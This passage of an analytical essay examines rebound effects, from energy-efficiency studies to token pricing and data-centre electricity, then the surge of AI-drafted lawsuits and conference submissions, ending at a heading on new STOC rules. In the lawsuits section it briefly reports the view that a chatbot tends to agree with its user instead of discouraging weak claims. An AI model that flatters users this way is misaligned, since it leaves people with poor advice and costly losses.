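Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021) tried to avoid most of these assumptions. They used monthly and quarterly US data on energy use, economic output and energy prices. Their statistical model predicts each series from the recent past of all three, then attributes the unexpected changes to independent shocks. They interpret one of these shocks as an improvement in energy efficiency and track energy use after it. If the shock initially cuts energy use by 1%, and energy use later returns to the level it would have reached without the shock, the rebound is 100%. They found a rebound of around 100% after four years.

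This method relies less on assumptions about how the economy works, but it does not measure efficiency improvements directly. It estimates them from falls in energy use that output and prices do not explain. If some of those falls had another, temporary cause, energy use would recover when that cause ended, and the recovery would look like a rebound. The result is a serious reason to doubt that American efficiency gains have saved much energy in total, but it is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Mexican comparison between neighbours.

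Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, but they also wrote that economists had a limited understanding of macroeconomic rebound, especially where efficiency leads to new inventions and faster productivity growth. Jevons was most interested in this kind of rebound.

### How small and large estimates can both be right

A rebound of 15% in a household study and one of 60% in an economy-wide study may describe the same improvement. Suppose that better appliances should save 100 units of energy. The figures below are invented, but they show how the rebound grows as a study counts more responses:

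| Responses the study counts | Energy saved | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| More use of the appliance in the first year | 85 | 15% |
| Also, other things bought with the savings | 75 | 25% |
| Also, more use by others as energy gets cheaper | 60 | 40% |
| Also, ten years of extra economic growth | 40 | 60% |

Each row is correct for the responses it covers. A family that wants a lower bill needs the first row, and a government planning to cut national emissions needs the last. Some of the later responses could also be negative, which means they would reduce energy use further. For example, if energy companies lose sales and shrink, they will use less energy themselves. The indirect rebound will also be small if people spend their savings on things that need less energy than average.

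Comparing participants with non-participants makes a field study convincing, but it misses effects that reach both groups. Suppose a much larger programme than Mexico's saved so much electricity that the price fell across the country. Participants and their neighbours would both use a little more because of the lower price, so comparing them would not reveal the increase. To measure it, researchers would need a second country like Mexico without the programme. No such country exists, so they use models and statistical assumptions.

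The rebound may also grow over time. A review by Labandeira and colleagues (2017), which Oman and colleagues cite, found an average price elasticity of energy demand of 0.21 in the short run and 0.61 in the long run. Someone whose heating becomes cheaper can turn up the thermostat right away, but moving to a larger house takes years. If people responded to better efficiency as they respond to lower energy prices, the rebound would grow from about a fifth to about three fifths. It would still be below 100%, though this calculation leaves out any effect on economic growth.

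The rebound also depends on how large the saving is relative to people's budgets. A new Mexican refrigerator saved a household about $13 a year, which is unlikely to change how the family lives or where anyone invests. In 1830 coal was a major cost of making iron, so using it more efficiently made iron cheaper, which in turn made railways and machines cheaper. The effects of efficiency gains vary so much that no single rebound figure applies to all uses of energy.

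### What a historical correlation can show

Oman and colleagues argue that something like Jevons's paradox, which they call the Generalized Jevons Paradox, holds for the whole world. They divide world economic output by greenhouse gas emissions and call the result energy efficiency. From 1900 to 2023, both efficiency and total emissions rose, and in a linear fit, efficiency accounts for 88% of the variation in emissions. They found similar patterns for water since 1960 and for nitrogen used in farming since the mid-1980s.

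They write that it is an empirical observation, not an economic law. But they also conclude that higher efficiency "leads to" higher total use, which is a causal claim that the correlation cannot support.

For example, suppose an economy's output grows by 3% a year because of a rising population and better education, while technology reduces the emissions from each unit of output by about 1% a year. Suppose also that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the technology, so the rebound is zero. After 123 years emissions have risen elevenfold, because output grew faster than efficiency. A straight line relating emissions to efficiency accounts for about 98% of the variation, an even closer fit than the IMF working paper's. Yet efficiency has prevented 70% of the emissions that would otherwise have occurred in the final year.

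Efficiency here is output divided by total emissions, so when emissions are growing, efficiency can rise only if output grows faster. The positive correlation between efficiency and emissions therefore adds little to the familiar facts that emissions rose and output rose more.

Oman and colleagues consider whether the correlation could be spurious, meaning that two things move together without either causing the other. They dismiss this in a footnote on the grounds that their variables mainly concern energy and the environment, and that they are not studying movements around the trend. But shared trends make unrelated series look connected, whatever the series measure. They also repeat the calculation with methods that give less weight to extreme values, which limits the effect of a few unusual years but does not correct for a century of growth in all the series.

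They also confuse switching between energy sources with using less energy. They cite Labandeira's low price elasticities as evidence that clean energy is a poor replacement for dirty energy, but those figures measure how much total energy use falls when energy gets more expensive. A country that replaces coal power with solar power may use just as much energy as before, so its total use is very weak evidence of how easily it made the switch.

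The historical examples in the working paper are more useful. They illustrate how a new fuel often adds to the use of an old one, because producing and using the new fuel takes materials that depend on the old one. Oman and colleagues call this energy symbiosis and distinguish it from rebound. It can raise consumption even when nothing becomes more efficient. In the 1930s, making a car took about seven tonnes of coal, so the spread of oil-powered transport increased demand for coal. At the start of the twentieth century, British mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of wood a year to hold up their tunnels, compared with the roughly 3.6 million cubic metres Britain burned as firewood each year in the mid-eighteenth century.

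They also describe a case in which coal use fell as efficiency improved. High coal prices during the First World War and the spread of electric motors led American industry to save fuel. By 1930 power stations emitted a fifth as much carbon per unit of electricity as in 1915, and American coal consumption fell after the war. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the fall, just as a century of rising emissions doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, because we don't know how much fuel people would have used without the improvements.

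A better test would use efficiency gains that were unrelated to economic growth, much as Duranton and Turner used old maps to study roads. For example, researchers could compare similar industries that had to meet a new efficiency standard in different years. Such a test would still miss effects that spread across the whole economy.

Efficiency gains over the past century were too slow to stop global emissions from growing, which is a good reason not to rely on efficiency alone to reduce them. But emissions could have grown this way whether the rebound was zero, 60% or more than 100%. If it was below 100%, as most direct measurements suggest, the world would have used even more energy without those gains.

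## Whether cheaper AI uses more computing and electricity

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. By comparison, American room air conditioners took ten years to become about 13% more efficient. Data centres still use more electricity each year. Greater efficiency may be driving this growth, as Jevons argued it did for coal, but the growth could also come from better models or from people who had never used AI before.

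### Tokens, money and energy

People discussing the Jevons paradox and AI often confuse the number of tokens used, the money spent on them and the energy needed to process them. These totals can move in opposite directions.

Suppose that the price of a token and the energy needed to produce it both fall tenfold. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.1, people use 12.6 times as many tokens, and total energy use rises by 26%. If it is 0.5, they use about three times as many, and total energy use falls by 68%. Token use grows a great deal in both cases, so its growth alone does not show whether greater efficiency has raised total energy use.

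Price and energy need not fall together. Electricity is only one of the costs of running a model, and competition can force a price down when the technology has not changed. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the prices of two models that July after making the systems that run them more efficient. But cheaper Chinese models had also put pressure on OpenAI to justify what it charged. If the price falls by a factor p and the energy per token by a factor g, total energy use changes by the factor

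p^e ÷ g

| Price per token | Energy per token | Elasticity (e) | Tokens | Spending | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÷10 | ÷10 | 0.5 | ×3.2 | −68% | −68% |
| ÷10 | ÷10 | 1.1 | ×12.6 | +26% | +26% |
| ÷10 | ÷5 | 0.8 | ×6.3 | −37% | +26% |
| ÷5 | ÷10 | 1.1 | ×5.9 | +17% | −41% |

When the price per token falls, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The same threshold applies to energy use only if energy per token falls at the same rate as price. In the third row, AI companies lose revenue while their data centres use more electricity, and in the last row their revenue rises while electricity use falls.

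### What happens when the price changes

The most careful estimate of the elasticity comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter, also the source of a16z's figures, and checked many of their market findings against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Demirer and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often host the same model at different prices, and they compared these hosts from day to day. If one host cuts its price and gains customers, a better model can't be the reason, because every host offers the same one. They found an elasticity just above 1 for a given model at a given host.

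They conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run. An elasticity of 1.1 was enough for backfire in the example above, but it may not be when it is measured for a single host, because a host that cuts its price also takes customers from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts each process 100 tokens a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 tokens. If 8 of those came from the other hosts, total use rose by 3 tokens in 1,000, or 0.3%, while the average price fell by about 1%. The elasticity is then 1.1 for the host but about 0.3 for the market.

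Other features of the study could bias the estimate. A host may cut its price because business is slow, which would make customers seem less responsive to price than they are, and Demirer and colleagues say they cannot fully remove this problem. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, and nearly half of their recent tokens were used for programming. Daily comparisons also miss anything new that developers later build around a cheaper model, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher.

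The study also shows that customers used efficiency gains mainly to move to better models rather than to pay less per token. As a result, the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025, even though the price of matching the best performance available in 2023 fell about a thousandfold.

A much larger price cut came in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price offer on two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. Three days into the offer, OpenAI cut its own prices, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Compared with the weeks before the offer, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, an OpenAI model that stayed at full price, rose about 11%.

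At a tenth of the old price, selling 13.8 times as many tokens brings in about 38% more revenue. But much of this growth in token use was probably not new demand for AI. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from rival companies.

That calculation compares shares, so it can't show how many tokens moved from one model to another. If every extra Terra and Luna token had been new and use of all other models had stayed the same, the rivals' share would still have fallen by six to seven percentage points. It actually fell by 5.3 points. Use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the offer, though it might have risen more without the competition.

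Price also doesn't easily explain how much customers used the models after the offer. If OpenAI's own reductions stayed in place, the price of both models doubled when the offer ended. Yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so some large accounts must have been growing quickly. All three models had launched on July 9, less than three weeks before the offer began, and customers may still have been discovering them.

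### Why spending has flattened

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that, across the whole platform, customers' use of paid tokens grew 52-fold and their spending 8.4-fold between early January and late November, while the average price per token fell by 84%. But from early October, spending stopped keeping up with use. In the latest four-week comparison in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), token use rose by 39% and spending did not rise.

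Other companies' data show faster growth in spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers a service that, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many companies' models. The service's customers spent 37% more in July 2026 than in June, although the average price per token fell. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. In those records, token use grew 11.1-fold and spending grew 4.7-fold.

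Anyone can turn such figures into an apparent elasticity by dividing the logarithm of the growth in tokens by the logarithm of the fall in price:

| Comparison | Tokens | Average price | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks | ×1.4 | −28% | 1.0 |
| Luna during the discount | ×13.8 | −90% | 1.1 |
| Terra during the discount | ×5.6 | −60% | 1.9 |
| OpenRouter, January to November | ×52 | −84% | 2.2 |
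| Ramp | ×11.1 | −58% | 2.8 |
| Vercel, July | ×1.6 | −14% | 3.2 |

Tunguz gives an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp instead of 2.8 because he uses a price fall of 43%, but his totals for tokens and spending imply a fall of 58%. He also gives 6.8 for OpenRouter. Customers' real response to price is unlikely to vary this much. The calculation treats all growth in use as a response to price, so it overstates the elasticity most when use is growing for other reasons and the price has hardly changed. If use of Vercel's service would have grown by 45% in July at unchanged prices, the elasticity there was about 0.6.

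The average price of tokens can also fall without any price cuts if customers shift toward cheaper kinds of token. Output tokens, which a model writes, and input tokens, which customers send to it, have different prices. Cached input, which the provider has already processed and stored, is much cheaper. According to OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much as cached input, and output costs 28 times as much.

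Suppose a chat user's tokens are 90% new input and 10% output, and cost on average 10 times as much as a cached token. The user then switches to an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. If 90% of the agent's tokens are cached, 9% are new input and 1% are output, the average cost falls by 81%, to 1.9 times that of a cached token. If the agent also uses 24 times as many tokens, the apparent price elasticity of demand is also about 1.9, even though no price has changed.

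EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter calculated an elasticity of 1.2 this autumn, down from 5.5 in the spring. Flat spending alongside falling prices also means an elasticity of about 1. The same OpenRouter data therefore do not support *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026), which takes the recent flattening to mean that the elasticity is falling ever closer to zero. At an elasticity near zero, spending would have dropped almost as fast as the price.

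A fixed budget would produce the same result. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, imagines a bank that has $2 million a year for reviewing contracts with AI. When the price of tokens falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a larger budget for a product that has become cheaper. Some companies have set such limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and has since capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month.

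Efficiency gains may save no electricity even when spending on AI stays flat. If the price and energy per token both fall tenfold and a bank processes ten times as many contracts, its spending and electricity use stay the same, which is a rebound of 100%.

It is also too early to conclude that AI spending in general has flattened. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies, and Tunguz notes that Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. He takes this as a sign that elasticity is well above 1, since sales grew faster after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which cost less per task. Customers may also have bought more because the model was better.

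### How cheap tokens lead to longer tasks

Estimates from daily price changes cannot include how developers redesign software as tokens get cheaper, a response that may prove larger than all the others. When tokens are expensive, a developer writes software that sends a model one careful prompt, but when they are nearly free, the developer can let an agent plan the work, try several approaches and check the results. Dubach mentions a recent theory paper's argument that agents calling a model hundreds of times per task could make demand rise faster than prices fall.

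The total elasticity has two parts, because people request more tasks and each task uses more tokens. Suppose the elasticity is 0.6 for the number of tasks and 0.7 for tokens per task. Neither alone is large enough for backfire, but they add up to 1.3, which is. After a tenfold price cut, people request 4 times as many tasks, each task uses 5 times as many tokens, and total token use rises 20-fold. If energy per token has also fallen tenfold, energy use doubles. A study lasting a few days would mostly detect the increase in tasks, because developers need months to redesign their software to use more tokens per task.

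Token use also grows faster than the length of a task, because an agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent resends everything, the first step uses 1,000 tokens, the second uses 2,000, and ten steps use 55,000 in total. A hundred steps use about 5 million, which is about 92 times as many as ten steps.

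OpenRouter classifies customer accounts by their behavior, such as how quickly one request follows another. Accounts that behaved like agents used 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people.

The average agent request used about 25 times as many tokens as a human one, but probably not 25 times as much computing. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens, and providers charge little for cached input partly because they don't have to process it again. By early November, the price per million tokens was 12 cents for agents and 41 cents for human users. At those prices, an average agent request cost about a cent, roughly seven times as much as a human one. If prices roughly follow computing, the difference in energy is also closer to seven times than to 25. But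 many of the agents' tokens went to cheap open-weight models, whose hosts may earn less on each token, so the lower price may not entirely reflect less computing.

The timing suggests that price did not start the move to agents. In early January, tokens used by agents cost more on average than those used by humans, $1.00 per million against $0.82, yet a month later agents were already using more tokens in total. OpenRouter attributes the shift to a few companies' models becoming good enough to work on their own for longer. Cheap open-weight models caught up later in the year, and the average price of agents' tokens then fell sharply. So better models probably raised demand first, and lower prices may then have multiplied use.

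Efficiency also makes more demanding models affordable. Dubach cites MIT researchers who found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models on standard tests rises 3- to 18-fold, because each generation is larger and uses more reasoning. A company that always buys the best model may therefore never see its bill fall.

### Electricity use in data centres

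Google processed 330 times as many tokens a month in May 2026 as in May 2024, according to Dubach. Electricity use has grown far more slowly. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 figures. That was 17% more than in 2024, while use in data centres that specialise in AI rose 50%. The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that use in AI-focused centres will triple.

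Simple questions account for very little of AI's electricity use. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a short AI-generated text would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If these uses make up a growing share of requests, the average energy per request can rise even while each kind of request becomes more efficient.

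A 50% increase in electricity alongside a tenfold gain in efficiency looks like a clear case of backfire. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI-focused centres spent all their electricity on answering requests, and that the energy for a given amount of work fell exactly tenfold in 2025. They must then have done 15 times as much work. Whether the efficiency gain caused backfire depends on how much that work would have grown without it. The table sets electricity use in 2024 at 100 and assumes that prices also fell tenfold:

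| Growth in use without the gain | Electricity without the gain | Electricity engineers would expect | Actual electricity | Elasticity | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 150 | 1.2 | 156% |
| 50% | 150 | 15 | 150 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 200% | 300 | 30 | 150 | 0.7 | 44% |

The actual figure is 150 in every row. In the first row, efficiency raised electricity use by half, while in the last it cut electricity use to half of what it would have been. According to the IEA, large AI companies reported that their active users tripled over the past year. If the new users would have started using AI anyway, and used it as much as earlier users did, the last row is closest to the truth. But some of them presumably started because AI had become cheap or free. Much of the electricity also went to training new models, which does not depend directly on how many requests people make.

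Shortages can also produce a large rebound. The IEA describes a scramble for grid connections, chips and capital, and expects a shortage of one kind of memory for AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Tunguz reports that the rent for AI chips from specialised cloud companies rose by 48% over the past year, even as the price of tokens fell. When chips are this scarce, a company that finds a way to answer a question with half as many will probably use the rest for more questions or for training. The data centre then uses as much power as before, so almost all of the saving disappears at first, whatever the elasticity of demand.

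Over several years, efficiency can also change how many data centres companies build. It may make new ones more profitable, as better furnace designs made new furnaces more profitable for Scottish ironmasters, or it may let companies meet demand with fewer. Construction also depends on investors' expectations. The IEA warns that data centres have grown too expensive for technology companies to finance from their own balance sheets, so a loss of confidence in financial markets could slow both construction and growth in electricity use.

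### Energy that AI saves or adds elsewhere

AI also changes how much energy people use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy use. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that data centres are likely to need in 2030.

AI may also make the economy grow faster, and a larger economy uses more energy. The IEA estimates that this would raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. Energy demand would rise less than output because most of the extra growth would come from services in rich countries, where energy use rises relatively little with income.

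These estimates can be roughly compared in the same units. If 13 EJ is 3% of the total, faster growth would add about 4 to 17 EJ. The projected electricity use of data centres in 2030 is another 3.4 EJ, though not all of it is for AI. With the full savings, AI would reduce energy use by about 5 EJ if growth were low and increase it by about 8 EJ if growth were high. With only half the savings, AI would increase energy use slightly even if growth were low.

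The savings are the least certain part of this sum. Data centres are already growing, but the savings depend on companies overcoming the barriers to using AI. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. The savings may also cause rebounds, as better delivery routes can.

Even the largest of these effects is a few per cent of global energy use, and the IEA considers energy policy and technology far more important. It expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

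The local effects can be much larger because data centres are big and close together. If a grid has little spare capacity, a new data centre can force the utility to build power stations and lines, which may raise everyone's bills. It can lower bills where the grid has capacity to spare, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. In the United States, some developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, most of it in the United States, and people living nearby will breathe the exhaust.

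### Data that would show a rebound

To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much AI people would have used if it had not become more efficient. An AI company could find out part of this by charging randomly chosen customers half price for a year and comparing their use with that of customers who pay full price. Both groups would have the same models and hear the same news about AI, so the difference in their use would come from the price.

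The experiment would also have to count the tokens customers buy from other companies, or switching would look like new demand. It should record how many tasks customers complete and how many tokens each task takes, to separate people who do more from people whose agents work for longer. Running it for a year would give developers time to redesign their products, which OpenRouter's 19-day offer did not. That offer also went to everyone at once, and Sol was a useful comparison only until August 17, when it was discounted too.

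Like the comparison of Mexican neighbours, even a good experiment would miss responses that affect both groups. If cheap tokens lead a start-up to launch a popular new product, customers in both groups may buy it. If investors fund more data centres because of efficiency gains, electricity use rises regardless of which group a customer is in.

To convert token counts into energy use, researchers would then need to know the energy per task for each kind of model and request, and the share of electricity used for training. AI companies have this information for their own systems, and the IEA is asking them to disclose their energy use more systematically.

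## What cheap AI output does to courts, reviewers and employers

A data centre's owner can build another one when demand for computing outgrows it, but American federal courts can't add a judge until Congress creates the post, and a magazine editor can't read faster just because more stories come in. Such institutions have coped partly because writing to them took effort. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI overwhelms any system that relied on this effort to limit volume. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions for a time in 2023 because it had received so many AI-generated stories. Schneier and Sanders report similar surges at newspapers, academic journals, legislatures, courts and employers.

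The effort of writing also gave readers information. A careful letter suggested that an applicant was capable and wanted the job, because less capable or less interested applicants rarely wrote one. By reducing that effort, AI can make submissions harder to judge even if their number stays the same.

### Why a few more cases can mean a long wait

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a month on average and receives 80. It has a fifth of its capacity to spare, but some cases still have to wait because they arrive at random. Several may come in on the same morning, and the staff can't use the previous week's quiet hours to handle them.

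Let λ be the number of cases that arrive each month, μ the number the office can handle, and T the average time from arrival to completion, in months. If λ cases arrive each month and each stays for T months, the office has λT cases in hand on average. A new case has to wait for those and then takes its own turn, and each takes 1/μ of a month. So T = (λT + 1)/μ, which simplifies to

T = 1/(μ − λ)

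This assumes that cases arrive independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that the staff deal with one case at a time.

| Cases arriving per month | Average time to completion | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |

A rise from 80 to 95 cases is only 19%, but it quadruples the average time. At 100 cases or more, the backlog grows without limit.

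The total delay that each new case causes for the others rises even faster. One more case delays the others by a combined six days when the office receives 80 cases a month, and by nearly four months when it receives 95.

Longer cases have a similar effect because they reduce capacity. If every case takes 10% more work, the office can handle only 91 a month. With 80 arrivals a month, the average time rises from 1.5 days to 2.8, and with 95 the office can't keep up.

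Staff in real offices can respond in ways the formula leaves out, such as dealing with urgent cases first, working late or skimming. If they skim, the overload leads to worse decisions instead of longer waits, and the problem won't show up in statistics on waiting times.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

The most detailed evidence of a flood comes from the American federal courts. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer, but few people used to, because a plaintiff has to choose the right court, state facts that support a legal claim and follow demanding procedures. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied records of more than 4.5 million civil cases since the 2005 fiscal year, leaving out those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed at around 11% for almost two decades and then rose quickly:

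| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs rather than defendants, and most of it was in types of cases where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Self-representation remained rare in areas such as patent and product liability. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year before 2023.

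The average case now involves more paperwork too. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing. Before AI, self-represented cases in the 54 of 94 districts with full data averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3, a rise of 38%. Because there were also many more of these cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. The average for cases with lawyers on both sides also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

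Shah and Levy found that the share of cases ending within 180 days of filing has stayed within its pre-pandemic range, both for self-represented people and for those with lawyers, even though by the queue formula more cases and longer cases should both increase delays. They measured this share for the cases filed in each month and left out any filed too recently to tell. Averaging the length of recently filed cases that have finished would have made the courts look faster than they are. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, the average is a year, but among cases filed in the past year, only the six-month ones have finished, so the courts would seem to have become twice as fast.

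The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be working longer or spending less time on each case. Many of the new entries may also need little attention, since a one-line scheduling order and a 40-page motion each count as one entry. The sharp rise in entries only began in 2025, so although there is no measurable queue yet, delays could still follow.

### Whether the new cases are weaker

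Shah and Levy found little sign that people were using AI to bring cases that were not worth the effort before. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63% after the arrival of AI, compared with 60% before. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, used about 2.8 million filings to measure the rise in self-representation, which he also puts at between five and six percentage points. He then compared complaints that appear to contain AI-generated text with others in civil rights and certain other cases. Excluding complaints written on standard forms and allowing for false alarms, he classified 13.9% of recent complaints as AI-drafted. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities than the others. Courts still dismissed 61.1% of them, compared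 with 53.6% of the others, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Nearly half of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the rest.

Cohen-Sasson blames the loss of two filters. Drafting a complaint used to be hard enough to deter people with weak cases. A lawyer might also have advised them not to sue, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. But people suing for the first time filed a disproportionate share of the flagged complaints, and they might have done worse whether or not they used AI.

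The two studies can be reconciled. If 13.9% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, they raise the overall rate by only about one percentage point. A real difference between AI-drafted and other complaints could therefore be hard to see in figures for all self-represented cases.

### How much of the rise AI caused

Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so researchers can't compare courts with and without them. Shah and Levy state that they do not identify a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". For their most direct evidence that AI played a part, they ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. They chose 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023,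 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that this shows only that people use AI to draft, as they now use it for everything. He said nobody has shown that AI is causing lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes the same objection in more detail and partly in the same words, so the two may not be independent. It points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and proposes two other causes: growing household debt and the federal government's retreat in 2025 from enforcing consumer and civil rights law.

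Hard times have increased self-representation before. Tashea cites a rise of nearly 13% in filings between 2007 and 2013, while Georgetown Law finds a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012 in Shah and Levy's own data. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with either the smaller one or Shah and Levy's description of the period as stable. But the number of self-represented cases in 2025 was 79% above its earlier average, so an effect the size of either rise would not explain all of the increase. Georgetown Law also argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer, but that would increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell.

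However, the concentration in simple cases is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it first appears. In Shah and Levy's model, people hire a lawyer if the benefit is worth the fee. AI reduces that benefit by making it easier to manage alone, which matters most in cases where many people were already close to going without a lawyer. But raising lawyers' fees by the same amount would have the same effect in the model, and so might anything else that made lawyers harder to afford.

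The retreat from enforcement coincides with the last year of growth, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. If an agency stops suing lenders on behalf of borrowers, some borrowers may sue for themselves. But the retreat does not explain the growth in 2023 and 2024, or why cases with lawyers on both sides now involve more paperwork.

Georgetown Law's criticism of AI detectors is partly justified. Such programs can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI, and nobody had tested Pangram on legal documents. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints largely answers the second point. It is less reassuring about the first, because lawyers wrote most of the complaints in the archive that Shah and Levy sampled. (Georgetown Law wrongly describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings.)

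Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that AI drafting may not explain the whole rise. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed constant, an increase in the self-represented share from 11.3% to 16.9% would mean that about 37% of recent self-represented cases were additional. He flagged only 13.9% of complaints, which would account for less than half of the increase even if none of them would have been filed without AI. AI could still have prompted some of the others, because people can ask a chatbot whether they have a case and then write the complaint themselves or fill in a form. Researchers could learn more by asking a random sample of new plaintiffs how they decided to sue and what they would have done without a chatbot.

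### More filings as access to justice

Some of these lawsuits deserve a hearing. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for alleged racial discrimination after they rejected his son. About 80 lawyers and legal organisations declined the case or did not help, according to Law360 Pulse, so he and his son used AI to draft the complaints. One university asked the judge to dismiss the suit, and Zhong partly defeated the request. He says AI is "a game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language.

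In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders argue that everyone should have the help with writing that rich people have always been able to hire. They object when a lobbyist uses AI to pass off many letters as the opinions of separate citizens, but not when a citizen uses it to describe a real experience to a legislator.

Shah and Levy's counts give some idea of what the new cases achieve. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days of filing rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by 2025. Over the same period, early dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The extra cases may be worthwhile even for a busy court if the typical settlement compensates someone for a real wrong, but they aren't if defendants are mostly paying to avoid legal fees. The court statistics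 don't record how much anyone received.

Georgetown Law objects to calling litigants without lawyers a "burden" and notes that filings by parties with lawyers have also grown. Shah and Levy describe those filings as essentially flat, but by their own totals there were about 12,900 more in 2025 than in an average year before AI, which is 41% of the growth in all civil cases. The queue formula applies equally to both groups, because a judge's time is equally scarce whoever uses it.

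State and local courts hear over 90% of US civil cases, charge lower fees and have simpler rules, so Shah and Levy expect the increase there to be even larger. Nobody has yet measured it in the same detail.

### Scientific papers

Reviewers of scientific papers face a similar increase in volume, but the new papers are not necessarily bad. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) warned that AI now helps people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They introduced the rules, but STOC's public list still reached 1,665 submissions.

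AI probably caused most of this increase, since submissions had been level before and the rules made submitting harder. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theoretical computer science conferences, compared with a year earlier. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years, though interest in machine learning was growing anyway.

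STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, a member has to write or arrange about 50 reviews, compared with 24 last year. Rejected papers add to the work because authors usually send them to another conference. If conferences accept a quarter of submissions and authors keep trying, a paper needs four attempts on average. If the number of papers doubles and the number of places doesn't, the acceptance rate falls to an eighth and the average rises to eight attempts. Some authors give up before then, but reviewers still read many papers several times.

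The committee adopted five rules, which it calls experiments:

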